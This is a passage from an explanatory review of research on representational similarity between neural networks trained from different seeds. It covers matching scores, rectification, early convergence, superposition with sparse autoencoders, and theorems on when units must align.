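The advantage was smaller for the networks trained on CIFAR-100, at most 64 percent, and one ResNet50 layer scored about 3 percent better after the rotation. For ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, the rotation lowered the average score by about 15 percent.

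### Conflicting results for untrained networks

Kapoor and colleagues also measured untrained networks, and their result conflicts with that of Brown and colleagues. Pairs of untrained networks scored lower than trained pairs on all three measures. Training raised the Procrustes score by an average of 145 percent in the first half of the layers and 494 percent in the second half.

The reason for the conflict is unclear. The two teams used different networks and training images. Brown and colleagues also averaged over layers, which could hide opposite changes in different parts of a network. The results partly overlap, since Kapoor and colleagues found that training barely changed the similarity of the earliest layers and sometimes lowered it. They explained that these layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even before training.

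Kapoor and colleagues' figures imply that part of the decline with depth exists before training. If training multiplies the score by about 2.5 in the early layers and by about 6 in the later ones, and the later layers still end up lower, they must have started much lower. A score of 0.4 in a deep layer may therefore reflect more shared learning than a score of 0.7 near the input. They measured this with rotations, not single units, so it may not hold to the same degree for one-to-one matching.

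Another finding bears on the limits of the 2015 method. Kapoor and colleagues used soft matching to compare every layer with every other, to see whether features form at different depths in different networks. Layers at similar depths matched best, even between different architectures. Individual features may still form at different depths, but comparing the wrong layers is unlikely to explain the low scores.

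They also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 altered image collections, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Early layers remained about as similar by the Procrustes score as they were on ordinary photographs, but later layers diverged. This supports the concern that two units may agree on photographs but disagree on other inputs, at least in later layers.

### Shared axes and the type of network

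Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in vision Transformers. They trained the same model from different seeds and compared the vector that each layer uses to collect information about the whole image. One-to-one matching gave about the same score on the original axes as on rotated ones.

They attribute the difference largely to rectification. A rectified unit never outputs a negative number, so a rotation can turn one rectified layer into another only if the result is never negative. The earlier rotation by 37 degrees fails this test because $b_2 = -0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$ is negative on any image that activates only $a_1$. If every unit is sometimes active alone, every entry in the rotation matrix must be zero or positive. The rows of a rotation matrix are also perpendicular to each other, which is possible without negative entries only if no two rows are positive in the same column.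 The only matrices that meet both conditions are those that reorder the units.

The argument explains why two rectified layers can't be exact rotations of each other, but not why they should have the same units, because two networks could learn different features.

Yamins and Nayebi think Kapoor and colleagues looked for shared axes in the wrong part of the Transformer. Each block adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, and nothing in that addition favors particular axes. But each block also contains a layer of units that each apply their own nonlinear function. Yamins and Nayebi expect shared axes in that layer and in the attention part of the block, which exchanges information between image regions. Their argument is mathematical, and matching those units across seeds would test it.

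### How early the networks converge

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the Procrustes comparison after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training images). Most of the eventual similarity was present after the first epoch, well before the networks reached their best accuracy. The networks trained without labels behaved the same way. The similarity between partly trained networks and a fully trained one also rose sharply in the first epoch and then leveled off.

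Kapoor and colleagues concluded that shared images, architecture and early training dynamics drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. Convergence within the first epoch is good evidence that the last part of training contributes little. It is weaker evidence that the task doesn't matter, because a network can learn a lot about the task from the more than one million labeled photographs in one epoch of ImageNet. The researchers did not determine when in the first epoch the networks converge.

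The networks trained without labels are better evidence, because they converge early without any information about the categories. But Morcos and colleagues had found that later layers become less alike when the labels are random, even with the same images and architecture. Images and architecture may be enough to produce much of the similarity, but the labels clearly influence the later layers. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures might miss changes after the first epoch.

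### Superposition as an explanation of poor matching

Two networks could learn the same features and still have poorly matched units if each network mixes the features differently. This mixing is called superposition, and features can share a unit in this way if they rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues suspected superposition in InceptionV1. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) later tested whether differences in mixing lower matching scores, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*.

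Two examples show how much the score could fall when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a unit in one network carries a single feature and its partner carries the sum of that feature and two others, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. If one network's units carry the sums of features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's carry the sums of 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, each unit shares only one feature with its best partner. Their correlation is 0.5, although both networks represent essentially the same features.

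Superposition is harder to undo than the mixtures in earlier examples. When $b_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $b_2 = a_1 - a_2$, two units carry two features, and a linear map can separate them. If 32 units carry 64 features, no linear map can recover all 64. But if only about six features are present at a time, the activations are often enough to work out which six.

Longon and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the two networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, called latents. It sets all but the few largest latents to zero, which encourages each latent to stand for one feature. The researchers then matched the two networks' latents instead of their units.

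They first tried this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Each of 64 features had a 10 percent chance of appearing in an example, and small networks with 8, 16 or 32 units had to compress the features and reconstruct them. Two networks of the same size trained from different seeds did arrange their shared features differently. Almost no unit in one network had a partner in the other whose mixture of these features correlated above 0.5 with its own.

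Replacing units with latents raised the soft-matching score considerably in the networks with 16 and 32 units. With 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the score came close to 1. With 8 units the score fell, probably because the two networks could represent only some of the features and learned different ones.

The results were mixed for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In a pair of ResNet50 networks, matching latents instead of units raised the score in a layer near the output but lowered it in an intermediate layer. In a pair of vision Transformers, it raised the score in both layers tested, and more in the deeper one. Longon and colleagues show the size of these changes only in charts. They report percentage gains only for predicting human brain responses to images, 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for the Transformer.

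They suggest that deeper layers have more specialized features, which are rarer and so easier to superpose. In intermediate layers, an autoencoder's errors may outweigh its benefits. This is plausible, but the method still has not explained poor matching in the middle of a convolutional network, where Li and colleagues' puzzle was greatest.

When Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network from the other, latents generally predicted the other network's units better than units did. But latents predicted the other network's latents worse than units predicted units, except in the largest artificial networks. This makes the interpretation less certain, because predicting latents from latents should have been easy if the autoencoders had recovered the same features in both networks. Longon and colleagues attribute the poorer predictions to accumulated errors from the two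 autoencoders, but acknowledge that an autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering those the network uses.

Superposition has therefore been shown to cause poor matching in small artificial networks, and it probably contributes to poor matching in the deep layers of real ones. No one yet knows how much of the mismatch it explains, because the true features of an image classifier are unknown. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*.

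### When hard tasks should make units agree

The contravariance principle is the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it should be more alike. In their 2026 paper, Yamins and Nayebi turned this idea into theorems about single units, asking when weak (linear) alignment of two layers leads to strong alignment of their units.

Their argument depends on the bend that rectification puts into each unit's output at zero. Suppose that before rectification Net1's units have the values $u$ and $v$, and Net2's have $u+v$ and $u-v$. A linear map converts one pair into the other exactly. After rectification, Net1's outputs bend where $u = 0$ or $v = 0$, while one of Net2's bends where $u + v = 0$. No weighted sum of Net1's outputs bends there, so no linear map can reproduce that Net2 output exactly. In the earlier example with these quantities, the best linear prediction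 explained only two thirds of the variance.

If two networks are weakly aligned both before this step and in the next layer, their units must therefore bend in the same places. This means the units are the same except for their order and scale. The argument covers only units that the task uses, meaning those whose input crosses zero on some images and whose output the next layer doesn't ignore. The theorem guarantees that

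$$\text{share of units matched} \ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can perform the task equally well. Yamins and Nayebi treat $m$ as a measure of the task's difficulty. If a layer has 384 units and the task requires at least 300, at least 78 percent of the units must match.

A further set of theorems does not assume that neighboring layers are already aligned. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, all the earlier layers are aligned too, and their units match. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what others compute. The theorems also exclude certain combinations of weights that would have zero probability if weights were drawn at random. Trained weights are not random, and Yamins and Nayebi say that whether training favors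 those combinations remains to be studied.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so the theorems also have approximate versions. In the backward version, an error at the last layer can grow by some factor at each earlier layer, and the guarantee depends on the square of the total growth. If the factor were 2 in each of five layers, the squared error would grow by a factor of 1,024. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the factors for any standard network, so it isn't known whether the guarantee is useful for AlexNet or ResNet50.

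They also report that Thobani and others, in 2025, compared AlexNet-like networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. The networks were close to linearly aligned at every layer before rectification. They were much less aligned after it, then became more aligned again at the next layer. This helps explain the poor results of Li and colleagues' mapping layer, which predicted activations after rectification. The same networks might have looked considerably more alike before rectification.

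Yamins and Nayebi take the pattern as a sign that the networks use their rectified units and put common information on shared axes. But if all the units matched up to order and positive scale, a linear map would work equally well after rectification. The drop in alignment therefore suggests that many units in these networks don't match, as in the 2015 experiments. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the alignment before rectification was only approximate and the task may not require every unit.

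Kapoor and colleagues' training curves are a more direct challenge to contravariance as an explanation. If the difficulty of the task forces networks to agree, they should become more similar as they get better at it, yet most of the similarity appears in the first epoch. The theorems could still be correct, because they describe which solutions are possible, not when training reaches them. In that case, something other than task difficulty would have made the networks similar early in training.

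Brown and colleagues' results for wide networks are easier to reconcile with the theory. Widening a layer raises $d$ without making the task harder, so the theory guarantees matches for a smaller share of units. It therefore gives no reason to expect better matching in a network 32 times as wide.

Yamins and Nayebi guess that $m$ is often a moderate or high fraction of a layer's width in practice, partly because larger models keep improving. They suggest measuring it by removing units or by retraining networks with a narrower layer. If $m$ is small in AlexNet's conv4, the theory never required the units there to match, but if it is close to 384, the networks fall well short of the alignment the theorem assumes.
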